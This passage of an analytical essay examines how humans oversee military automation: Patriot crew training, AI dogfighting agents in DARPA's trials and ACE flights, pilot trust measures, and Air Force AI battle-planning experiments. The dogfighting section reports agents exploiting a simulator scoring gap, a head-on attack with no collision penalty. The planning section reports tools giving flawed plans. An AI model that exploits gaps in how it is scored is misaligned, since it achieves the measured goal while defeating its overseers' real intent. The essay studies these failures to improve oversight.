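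The Royal Air Force's inquiry listed training as only one of eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the Tornado's faulty equipment and poor planning of air routes. Hawley's diagnosis also comes from a study of two cases after the fact, with no better-trained crews for comparison. The 1992 paper makes it more persuasive than most such studies. A senior member of the Army's investigating team read the paper years later and told Hawley that it had predicted everything that happened.

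### Routine and adaptive expertise

Hawley and colleagues distinguish two levels of skill. Routine expertise is the ability to handle situations that are what they appear to be. Adaptive expertise is the ability to notice that a situation is not ordinary, stop following the drill and work out what is happening. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado correctly used routine expertise on a case that needed adaptive expertise. The US Navy had reached a similar conclusion about its own training after the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

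Adaptive expertise depends on calibrated trust. Crews should learn how reliable the system is at each of its functions, what causes its errors, and which conditions make them likely. To teach them this, developers must test the system until it fails and be "brutally honest" with crews about the results. Hawley and colleagues admit that even well-prepared operators may not be able to adjust their trust this finely.

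Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, turn these ideas into practical advice:

- Crews master ordinary air battles first, then face confusing scenarios with surprises that nobody has told them about.
- An expert watches and explains straight afterwards why each decision was right or wrong.
- Trainers replace scenarios often, because after about three uses trainees recognise them and play to win the exercise.
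- Trainers vary the surprises. Crews who only rehearse the two shootdowns will learn to spot those two faults and may believe they have seen everything that can go wrong.

Crews also need a way to test a classification. Since 2003, instructors have taught trainees to query the system for evidence that confirms or refutes what it has reported. An instructor could build an exercise on the Tornado case in which the same symbol sometimes represents a real anti-radiation missile, sometimes a friendly aircraft with failed identification equipment, and sometimes a false track. The crew would have to check whether the object is on a known return route, whether a neighbouring battery sees it too, and whether its path still fits a missile after another 20 seconds. The exercise needs to include real missiles because a crew that met only false alarms would do well in training by holding fire, and would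 learn to do the same when a real missile arrived.

Hawley and Mares examined one Patriot battalion's training programme, which already moved from basic to advanced skills in stages. New soldiers had to master the basics within 90 days of arriving, qualify as part of a crew within 180, and handle a high-intensity air battle within 270. Experts interviewed for the project described the 180-day certificate, the standard entry level for Patriot crews, as no more than a "learners permit". Hawley and Mares approved of the programme's structure but thought even 270 days too short to produce an expert.

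### What the Army changed

Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that the system can be wrong. The Army increased oversight of firing decisions and added incidents like those of 2003 to training. It also gave Patriot a setting called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With Weapon Safe on, the system can't fire at a track until an operator explicitly consents, so an operator who does nothing now rejects the output. This gives commanders what they wanted from standby without the trap that caught the tactical director.

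Results were poor at first. In 2006 the Army tested new software meant to correct the faults of 2003. Before the test, Hawley's team saw the test unit complete its training events without reaching the required performance. During the test, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". The crews knew about the real shootdowns by then, so knowing in general that the system could fail was evidently not enough. The test can't show how much of the trouble came from the software and how much from the training.

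The team then worked with the Air Defense School to demonstrate the kind of training the team had recommended, with expert instructors, purpose-built lessons and soldiers from a working Patriot unit. Hawley reports that the results were positive on every criterion but gives no figures. Units could later buy the training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team thought mattered more. Around the same time, the Pentagon's chief tester said that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

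Cobb, Brent and colleagues reviewed nine years of research on Patriot in *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems* (2014). Training was still organised around individual tasks at the time, and they found continuing problems with operators' expertise, fading skills and communication within crews. They proposed a new way of deciding what to teach, based on how experts and whole teams work, and the Air Defense School agreed to try it on the air-battle part of the course.

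By 2017, according to Hawley, courses were still not much longer, and most changes were additions to old curricula. Soldiers moved to other posts before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script and crews met something they had not trained for.

A friendly fire incident in Kuwait in 2026 may also have involved Patriot, but its cause is too uncertain to support conclusions about training. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that most observers blamed a Patriot battery operated by Kuwait. Anonymous sources in the Wall Street Journal blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet instead, and the official investigation was still under way when the magazine article appeared.

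### Can training make people reliable monitors?

Hawley became less optimistic over 35 years of work on Patriot. In 2006 he and his colleagues set out how to train crews to supervise the system. By 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for supervising a nearly autonomous system, and called reliable supervision of complex automation "an unreasonable performance expectation". People can't stay alert for long when nothing happens, and those who only watch lose track of the situation they may suddenly have to judge. Better automation makes this worse, because the longer a system works without error, the less carefully people check it. It is also contradictory to automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, then rely on a person to notice when the machine gets it wrong.

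This argument overstates the role of poor vigilance in the two shootdowns. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado noticed its symbol at once, sent a query and made a decision. In the other shootdown, the tactical director was also paying attention and gave an order. They failed because they misjudged the system's output or misunderstood what it would do next. Training could improve both, even if it cannot keep a person alert through 23 quiet hours. But Hawley's point about losing track of the situation still applies, since a crew that has followed the evening's flights is more likely to recognise a returning Tornado.

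Hawley and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder, which found that people can manage imperfect automation if they know in advance what its flaws are and where they come from. The Patriot crews of 2003 had no such warning, so their failure doesn't show that well-informed crews would fail too. The later tests are less encouraging, although the crews in the 2006 test were also poorly trained.

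A third reply is that some organisations work with dangerous technology and rarely have accidents, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Their staff study near misses, distrust simple explanations and let the person with the most expertise decide, whatever their rank. Hawley admires these organisations, but says that Patriot units do not meet their standard and that few people can stay wary indefinitely. Their success is also weaker evidence about monitoring than it seems, because air traffic controllers and deck crews are busy directing traffic for most of their shift, whereas a Patriot operator in automatic mode mostly waits.

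This suggests changing the operator's task as well as the training. Under Weapon Safe, the system doesn't fire until operators decide, so they no longer have to catch a mistake before the system acts on it. They still need the skill to decide well, and Hawley's team was mildly surprised to find that each improvement in the design created a need for more training. But if dozens of ballistic missiles arrive together, crews who insist on approving every launch will let some through, and Hawley accepts that automatic mode is then the right choice. Commanders and crews have to choose the mode before the attack, based on what else is flying.

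## AI fighter pilots: tactics that human training forbids

Unlike a Patriot crew, which can choose the system's mode before an attack begins, a pilot in an aircraft that flies itself has to judge manoeuvres as they happen, and some last less than two seconds. In 2020 a computer program beat an experienced American pilot five times in a row in simulated dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft). Its main tactic was a head-on gun attack that the pilot's training rules forbid.

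### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether AI could learn to dogfight. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), who helped run the contest at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describe it in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Eight teams each built an agent, a program that controls a simulated F-16 fighter. In August 2020, the agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the other agents. It then faced "Banger", an F-16 pilot and graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, who flew in a virtual-reality headset. The agent won 5–0, mostly with quick kills at the merge, when two fighters first meet.

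According to the Center for Public Integrity, Heron's agent turned towards its opponent at once, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Banger never fired a shot. After four defeats, he said that "the standard things that we do as fighter pilots are not working" (The Next Web, 2020). In the fifth round, he used hard turns and a dive to avoid the early head-on passes. He lasted longer but still lost.

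In training, American fighter pilots normally may not attack head-on or come within 500 feet of each other. The rule prevents accidents, but it also makes sense in combat, because a pilot who blows up an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and wreck the engine.

Heron's agents developed the head-on attack during training, without anyone programming it. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), the company's vice president, Brett Darcey, says that the agents earned rewards mainly for pointing their nose at the target and for their distance from it. As they all became good at conventional dogfighting, they could rarely get behind one another, and many fights ended in draws. Heron kept the agents that still won, which had begun to open with a head-on shot.

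### How the scoring favoured the attack

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain how the simulator decided who won. They built the agent that came second, for the defence company Lockheed Martin. The simulator had no bullets. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

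(3000 − *d*) / 2500,

which rises from 0 at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight without a loser ended in a draw after five minutes. The published rules include no penalty for colliding or for flying through debris.

A rough calculation shows how much this omission matters. Two jets flying straight at each other at 500 miles per hour each would cross the whole gun zone in 1.7 seconds. Suppose one holds its course and the other fires until it has to turn to avoid a collision. If the firing jet turns at nine times the force of gravity, the hardest turn Banger made, its nose leaves the target almost as soon as the turn begins.

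| Distance by which the firing jet must miss | Distance at which it must start turning | Share of the possible damage it inflicts |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | After leaving the gun zone | 100% |
| 100 feet | About 1,200 feet | 51% |
| 500 feet | About 2,700 feet | 1% |

A pilot who keeps to the 500-foot rule therefore gains almost nothing from the attack, while an agent that passes at 100 feet does half of the possible damage. Like the agent, Banger was in no physical danger, but he followed the rule because he had trained under it for years.

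The simulator also gave the agents the opponent's exact position, speed and heading, without the errors of real sensors. Darcey admits this was an advantage. DeMay and colleagues designed Banger's display to give him matching information, but he had to read it and then aim by hand to within one degree.

Lockheed's agent also took head-on shots and beat a weapons instructor graduate 5–0. Two teams using different learning methods had found the same attack, so it wasn't a quirk of one program. But both agents had trained for the same simulator, so their agreement doesn't show that the attack would work outside it. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, wondered whether the winning agent was "latching onto some weird digital artifact".

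Darcey says that when opponents refused the head-on pass, Heron's agent manoeuvred conventionally, got behind them and won. So it may have been a very good dogfighter even without the disputed attack, though it still had perfect information in those fights.

The attack was a correct output in the simulator because it achieved the goal and broke no rule. As advice to the pilot of a real F-16, it was probably wrong, because the rules left out every pilot's assumption that the aircraft should survive its own attack. UPS's first routing program had the same kind of fault, because its formula ignored how the van was loaded.

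A manoeuvre that is wrong for a jet carrying a pilot can be right for a drone. The military analyst Peter Singer suggests using AI-flown aircraft to draw enemy fire away from human pilots. A commander willing to lose a cheap drone might also accept a high risk of damage from debris in return for destroying an enemy fighter.

### What a pilot would need to know

A pilot whose aircraft suddenly turns head-on towards an enemy can't tell from the manoeuvre alone whether it is sound. The pilot would benefit from knowing what the agent was rewarded for in training and, above all, whether it was penalised for collisions. The pilot should also know how accurately the sensors are tracking the enemy, because an agent trained on perfect position data may aim badly or turn away too late when the position is wrong by 100 feet.

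Before anyone flies with the tactic, developers can test it by adding collisions, debris and sensor errors to the simulator, retraining the agent, and checking whether it still attacks head-on. If it stops, the old scoring probably produced the tactic. If it continues, pilots have a reason to take the tactic seriously, though the new simulator may leave out something else. Pilots can't run these tests during the attack, which lasts 1.7 seconds, so they have to learn the results beforehand.

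Darcey points out that a human wouldn't fly these head-on passes. In a two-against-two fight, an agent that expected its human wingman to fly one would react badly when the wingman didn't.

### Real flights under human rules

The trials were a precursor to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a larger DARPA programme that put AI agents into a real aircraft, the X-62A. Engineers can program this two-seat F-16 to handle like other aircraft. ACE's agents first flew it in December 2022, with a safety pilot on board. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

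By September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month the X-62A flew dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

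These agents had to obey rules that the simulated ones did not. A Defense Department statement quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) lists them:

- stay within the aircraft's flight limits
- avoid the ground and other aircraft
- follow the training rules for combat
- respect the zones in which weapons may be used
- fire only with a clear line to the target

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, and that the team added these before the live flights. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes a DARPA video about the programme that reports no violations of the training rules.

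The flights showed that a learned agent can dogfight within human rules. They didn't settle whether the AlphaDogfight attack was sound, because the jets came no closer than 2,000 feet, compared with 100 feet in the simulator. Officials also kept the results of the dogfights secret. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that ACE's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said that asking who won missed the nuance of the tests. His position is reasonable for safety tests, but without the results outsiders can't judge how good the agents' tactics were.

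The safety pilots' record is also hard to interpret. If the agents did nothing dangerous, the pilots were right to leave them engaged every time, and the flights never tested the pilots' ability to recognise a bad manoeuvre. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force's Test Pilot School, said in the video that there was no civil or military procedure for certifying machine-learning agents that control an aircraft.

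Automatic limits could take over part of the safety pilot's job. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests on the X-62A of a system that keeps the aircraft within its limits by blending the commands it receives with those of a backup controller. With a human flying the aircraft, the system completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits. A safety pilot with such a system would no longer have to catch manoeuvres that break a written limit, but would still have to judge whether permitted manoeuvres are unwise.

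### Measuring trust by where pilots look

ACE's main purpose was to raise pilots' trust in combat autonomy. According to DARPA's *ACE* page, the pilot chooses targets and plans the battle while the agent flies the aircraft. The pilot must trust the agent enough to have time to plan, but still check it often enough to catch mistakes. The programme therefore set out to measure pilots' trust and calibrate it to the agent's reliability.

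Much of this research used L-29s, old two-seat jet trainers that the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory had fitted with sensors. A test pilot worked on a battle-management task while an agent fought a dogfight. According to Leonida (2021), in *Automating Flight Control*, the agent generated commands and a safety pilot carried them out. Researchers tracked the test pilot's head and eyes, counting time spent looking out of the window as checking the agent and time spent on the battle-management task as trusting it. They also considered a measure from self-driving cars, the distance travelled between human takeovers.

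In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) tested real-time measures of trust with nine pilots in nine live-flight scenarios. Each pilot managed a mission while monitoring an agent in a dogfight. The researchers recorded three possible signs of trust: whether the pilot disengaged the agent, how often the pilot checked it, and the pilot's mental workload in real time. They validated these signs against conventional trust questionnaires.

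A questionnaire records what a pilot believes about the agent, so another measure of trust that agrees with it doesn't show that the belief is right. Two pilots may both rarely glance outside, one because the agent is reliable in this kind of fight and the other because the planning task takes all their attention. A pilot who takes over may have prevented a crash or spoiled a winning attack. Highland and colleagues accept that researchers still need to sort measured trust into appropriate trust, over-trust and under-trust.

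Training pilots to recognise when an agent's unfamiliar manoeuvres are correct requires a record of whether the agent was right each time. As with air traffic controllers and Patriot crews, researchers could create this record by mixing sound but unfamiliar manoeuvres with faulty ones in a simulator.

### A test for over-trust

ACE did have a definition of the two errors. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, sets it out in slides for SoarTech, the company that led the first phase of the trust research, and credits it to a 2020 paper by Okamura and Yamada. It uses three probabilities:

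- *P*(auto) is the chance that the agent will succeed at the task.
- *P*(man) is the chance that the pilot would succeed by hand.
- *P*(trust) is the pilot's own estimate of *P*(auto).

A pilot over-trusts the agent when they believe it is better at the task than they are, but it is actually worse (*P*(trust) > *P*(man) > *P*(auto)). A pilot under-trusts the agent when they believe it is worse than they are, but it is actually better (*P*(trust) < *P*(man) < *P*(auto)).

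Suppose a pilot flying manually would win 60% of dogfights. The agent would win 80% of fights at high altitude but only 40% of those near the ground. If 75 of 100 fights are at high altitude and 25 are near the ground, the agent would win 60 + 10 = 70.

| Pilot's estimate of the agent | 75 high fights (agent wins 80%) | 25 low fights (agent wins 40%) | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% in every fight | Correctly leaves it on: 60 wins | Over-trust, leaves it on: 10 wins | 70 |
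| 50% in every fight, after a strange manoeuvre | Under-trust, takes over: 45 wins | Correctly takes over: 15 wins | 60 |
| 80% high and 40% low | Correctly leaves it on: 60 wins | Correctly takes over: 15 wins | 75 |

The pilot in the first row estimates the agent's average success rate correctly but still over-trusts it in a quarter of the fights. Training that taught pilots only the overall success rate would produce this result. The pilot in the second row lost confidence in the agent in every situation after seeing one odd manoeuvre, and does worse than a pilot who never takes over.

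The definition does not cover pilots' misjudgements of their own ability. If the same pilot expected to win 85% of fights by hand, they would take over at high altitude despite knowing that the agent wins 80%. This would not count as under-trust, because 80% is above the pilot's true success rate of 60%. Fighter pilots may need accurate feedback on their own results as much as on the agent's.

To apply the test in flight, the system must estimate *P*(auto) at that moment. ACE's researchers planned to base the estimate on how the agent had performed in similar situations, and to show the pilot a line such as "75% chance of win in next 30 seconds". Taylor reports that the estimate was difficult to compute and had to be reliable to be useful. It will be least reliable for a new tactic, because there are few similar situations to draw on.

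Taylor's team tried two other cues in a virtual-reality cockpit. One showed the agent's assessment of whether it was attacking, defending or neither. Pilots found it useful, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The other showed the direction and force of the next turn a few seconds ahead, but it wasn't fully working when pilots evaluated it. The agent reassessed the fight many times a second, so the designers had to slow the displays enough for people to follow. The cues could prepare a pilot for a head-on attack but wouldn't show whether it was a good idea.

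### Redirecting the pilot's attention

A later ACE experiment tested an attention calibration system, designed to help correct how pilots divided their attention between watching the agent and doing their other work. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) had pilots do non-flying tasks connected with the fight while their aircraft performed real combat manoeuvres, though the agents' control of the aircraft was simulated. The pilots flew with and without the system, and Smith and Schnell recorded their gaze, head position, workload, trust and task performance.

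With the system on, the pilots performed their tasks better, trusted the agents more and had a lower mental workload. The gain in task performance is useful in itself, since handing over the flying is meant to free the pilot for other work. The rise in trust is an improvement if the pilots had trusted the agents too little, but a danger if they had already trusted them too much. Better performance on the other tasks doesn't show which, because a pilot who stopped checking the agents might also do those tasks better.

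### Preparing pilots for uncrewed wingmen

The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly and fight alongside crewed ones. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 an F-22 pilot controlled one of these jets in flight for the first time, giving high-level directives to an FQ-44 made by Anduril. In November, several of the aircraft flew in formation and carried out tactics against opponents beyond visual range, according to Stassis's *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. They used software from Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021.

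Most of the preparation the Air Force has made public consists of tests and exercises, not courses for ordinary squadron pilots. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) describes Emerald Flag as a new opportunity to test how the drones work with crewed aircraft. Future test pilots get some direct experience. In 2024 the Iowa laboratory took two L-29s to the Test Pilot School for 30 days. *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner* (Kohler) reports that students made evaluation flights and tried helmet tracking and large touchscreens. During the visit, instructors also used the aircraft for Have Fortitude, a research project on trust in autonomy. This teaches test pilots to evaluate such systems, but it falls well short of training squadron pilots to recognise a wingman's mistakes.

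The Air Force has a practical reason to involve squadron pilots early. General Mark Kelly, a former head of Air Combat Command, insisted that pilots would resist the drones unless they were completely satisfied that the drones were safe to fly with. However, the Patriot crews of 2003 were also satisfied with their system, and it is easier to satisfy pilots than to develop their judgement.

Directing a drone wingman also differs from sitting in an aircraft that an agent flies. The pilot may be miles away and can't feel the turn or see the enemy through the window, so time spent looking outside no longer measures how much the pilot checks the agent. The pilot can follow the wingman's manoeuvre only on a display, which may also have to cover several other drones.

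On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, said that the mental load on operators generally was already "literally overwhelming". Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that Cropsey wants the controls to be as intuitive as a phone's, however complex the system behind them. Simpler displays would leave pilots more time to think, but if designers remove the enemy's estimated position and its margin of error, pilots will lose the evidence they need to tell a bold attack from a collision course.

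## AI battle plans: how planners judge options they would not have chosen

Staff in a military headquarters offer the commander several courses of action, or plan options, to approve, change or reject. AI tools can now draft these options in seconds. A commander who approves a strange battle plan may wait days for the result, whereas a pilot usually sees within seconds whether an agent's manoeuvre has worked.

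### A plan whose point the commander cannot see

Simpson expects AI planning tools to sometimes confirm or slightly improve on what a commander would have chosen, and at other times to recommend actions that look wasteful or dangerous. He thinks the second kind of recommendation probably offers the greatest advantage, because a surprising, well-calculated plan can throw an enemy off balance. He calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and uses AlphaGo's move 37 as his model.

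In his example, the system recommends sending a tank into a town. Commanders normally send infantry, because enemy soldiers on foot can easily attack tanks among buildings. The system may have calculated that the town is almost certainly empty and that only a tank has the speed and firepower to drive the enemy from positions they are still preparing on the far side, which would cut off a vital bridge. If the commander can't see those calculations, the recommendation looks like a blunder.

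A commander who rejects an unfamiliar AI plan can defend that decision by the accepted principles of warfare, but may give up a decisive advantage. Accepting the plan may send forces to the wrong place, which makes the mission less likely to succeed and may get soldiers killed. Simpson adds that even a good plan of this kind usually moves danger from some soldiers to others. For example, holding back a larger reserve protects the soldiers in it but exposes those in front, who may never know that an ordinary plan would have put them in less danger.

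Even if the system's reasoning is hidden, staff can ask what would have to be true for its plan to work. The tank plan, for example, depends on the town being empty, which a drone could check. Simpson therefore goes too far in arguing that the commander can judge the plan only by the system's general reliability because it contradicts the principles the commander would otherwise use.

A system's reliability is also hard to establish for the plans that matter most, the surprising ones. Simpson accepts that a commander would have trained with the system and seen its record, but thinks this reduces the need for trust without removing it. Suppose one recommendation in 50 is surprising. Five hundred exercises would then produce about ten, and if eight of them succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

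### Who is responsible for the result

Simpson first imagines a ship's defence system that has to hit 1,000 targets in five seconds while an operator holds down a button to approve the strikes. The operator is formally in control but has no time to judge them, so it would be wrong to blame the operator for a mistake. Simpson thinks a commander who can't understand a plan is in the same position. A commander who uses an approved system as directed is not to blame if its plan fails, and would not deserve praise for a victory either. Responsibility moves to the institutions that tested the system, authorised it and regulate its use.

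Simpson then considers an objection from medicine, where some ethicists argue that a patient may reasonably choose a doctor's advice, which comes with an explanation, over better advice from a machine. He replies that patients take the risk of following worse advice for themselves, whereas commanders take it for soldiers who have to obey. He argues that commanders have a duty to follow the system's plans if the military knows they are better for the mission and for soldiers' safety.

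The argument depends on the military knowing this. It would also give commanders an incentive to accept every plan, because they would be blamed for rejecting a good one but not for following a bad one. UPS drivers faced a similar incentive with ORION.

### Why a battle is harder to learn than a game

AlphaGo Zero could practise on millions of games under the real rules of Go, but nobody can repeat a war. A planning system has to learn from simulations, exercises and past campaigns, all of which contain assumptions about how the enemy behaves. A plan that wins in simulation may exploit a gap in the simulator, as the AI fighter pilots' head-on attacks may have done. Simpson acknowledges that training can't reproduce the actual enemy, who will also adapt once fighting starts. New plans will keep surprising commanders, and the record of old ones will become less relevant.

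The goal is also less clear than in a game. Simpson notes that choosing what a system should maximise has much larger consequences in real life. A system told to maximise the chance of taking a bridge today might produce a plan that meets that goal but uses up ammunition the commander needs next week.

Even the outcome doesn't settle whether a plan was correct. Simpson points out that once a commander adopts one course of action, nobody can find out what the other would have achieved. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) gives an example of a sound plan that looked reckless. In 1863 the American general Ulysses Grant cut his army off from its supplies to attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman predicted defeat but followed orders, and the city fell. The example shows that experts can misjudge a good plan, but not how often plans that look reckless succeed, since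 many others in military history failed. Sherman also knew Grant and had reasons to trust his judgement, while no one yet has such reasons to trust a new planning system.

### The Air Force's planning sprints

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams build the tools, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, try them in simulated combat. In the first experiment, in 2025, crews worked through a scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the prototypes, according to ExecutiveGov. The Air Force reported that AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

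| Experiment | Task | People alone | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon system for each target | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan an action and the forces to support it | About 19 minutes, 48% of options viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify possible actions, choose weapons and plan support | One task in 50–60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time, by one officer's account |

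Not all the machine's plans in DASH 2 would have worked, according to Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project (*Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, Breaking Defense, 2025). In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said the software might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. Such a plan looks ordinary, and only someone who knows the weapon would notice the mistake.

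The official account is more positive but doesn't contradict him. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one correction to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At more than 100 a minute, that is far more than anyone could check, and if 70% were valid, each tool would have produced more than 1,800 invalid solutions.

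Operators therefore depend on how the software ranks its options. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes ranked lists, often with reasons, that gave battle managers more confidence in their choices. The lists also included ships, satellites and Army missile batteries, which Air Force crews rarely use. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said that if he needed to investigate something, he would automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft, though a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He added that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. Without that training, he might not have been able to tell a valid but unfamiliar option from a bad one.

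The most impressive figures came from DASH 3, where 97% of the best tool's options were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of those from American, Canadian and British personnel, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* why the people were at a disadvantage. The organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under stress. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, which people forgot or misremembered, while the company behind the 97% had carefully converted all of the documents into a form its software could use.

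The 97% figure is also for the best of several tools, and the Air Force hasn't published the others' rates. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, on problems the crew had trained for. But real wars also produce unfamiliar problems and tired staff, so the result is relevant to the conditions in which commanders might want help.

The 97% is weak evidence of whether the tools had stopped making the mistake with cloudy weather, because the simulation couldn't fully include weather. The organisers announced its effects themselves, for example by declaring an airfield closed.

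### Who decides that a plan is viable

The Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Neither its official account nor Ohlund's interview identifies the graders, defines "viable and tactically valid", or indicates whether the graders knew which plans came from a machine. The standard matters because graders would judge an unfamiliar plan differently under each possible one.

Graders could check only whether aircraft have enough fuel, weapons can reach their targets and forces can arrive on time. An odd plan would pass these checks as easily as a normal one, but passing wouldn't show that the plan was good. If graders instead took "tactically valid" to mean that a plan follows accepted tactics, they would mark down the plans Simpson considers most valuable, such as sending a tank into the empty town or Grant's march on Vicksburg.

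In the second case, the 97% would mean that the tool hardly ever surprised the experts. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a starting point, which suggests that the plans were fairly conventional. DASH 3 is therefore good evidence that software can quickly produce acceptable plans, but weak evidence that it produces brilliant ones or that officers would recognise them.

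Automatic scoring has the opposite weakness. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) presents 50 invented planning cases for testing software, and scores plans by a quality formula, a checklist based on military doctrine, and a wargame check. It warns that these measures may reward plans that experts would reject. When the experts' judgement differs from the score, either could be wrong. The organisers of an experiment could play the disputed plans several times against a skilled opposing team, without telling the players who or what had written them. If plans that the experts had rejected kept winning, the experts' standard would need correcting.

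The 2026 experiments have not settled the question, since the reports on two of them don't give the share of plans that were viable. In May, the MASH experiment combined tools from different companies into one process and included Space Force personnel. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions. A later DASH used scenarios written by veteran operators and displayed measurements of the planning process as crews worked, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, where graders will find it even harder to agree on which plans are viable.

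### Cadets and the public

The DASH figures describe the plans, not how well people judged them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) examines how future officers respond to advice that may be wrong. It notes that rejecting good advice can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. For example, the combat system of the cruiser Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

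The researchers compared 236 cadets at West Point, a US Army officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries, of similar age, who had also attended university. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

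In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and randomised whether the advice was right. The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to check the recommendation.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
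|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched when the AI advice was wrong (statistical estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military education and AI training may be the reason, but acknowledge that the study can't prove it. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. However, they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar, and they did not test cadets before and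 after training.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The numbers don't support this. About half of the advice was correct, so 44.4% of all rounds is nearly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. A figure that high must include many people who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice. The study therefore shows that cadets accepted wrong advice less often, but not how often either group rejected correct advice.

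Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was said to be well tested and 4.6% when it was not. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but it couldn't help here because the adviser said to be well tested was wrong just as often.

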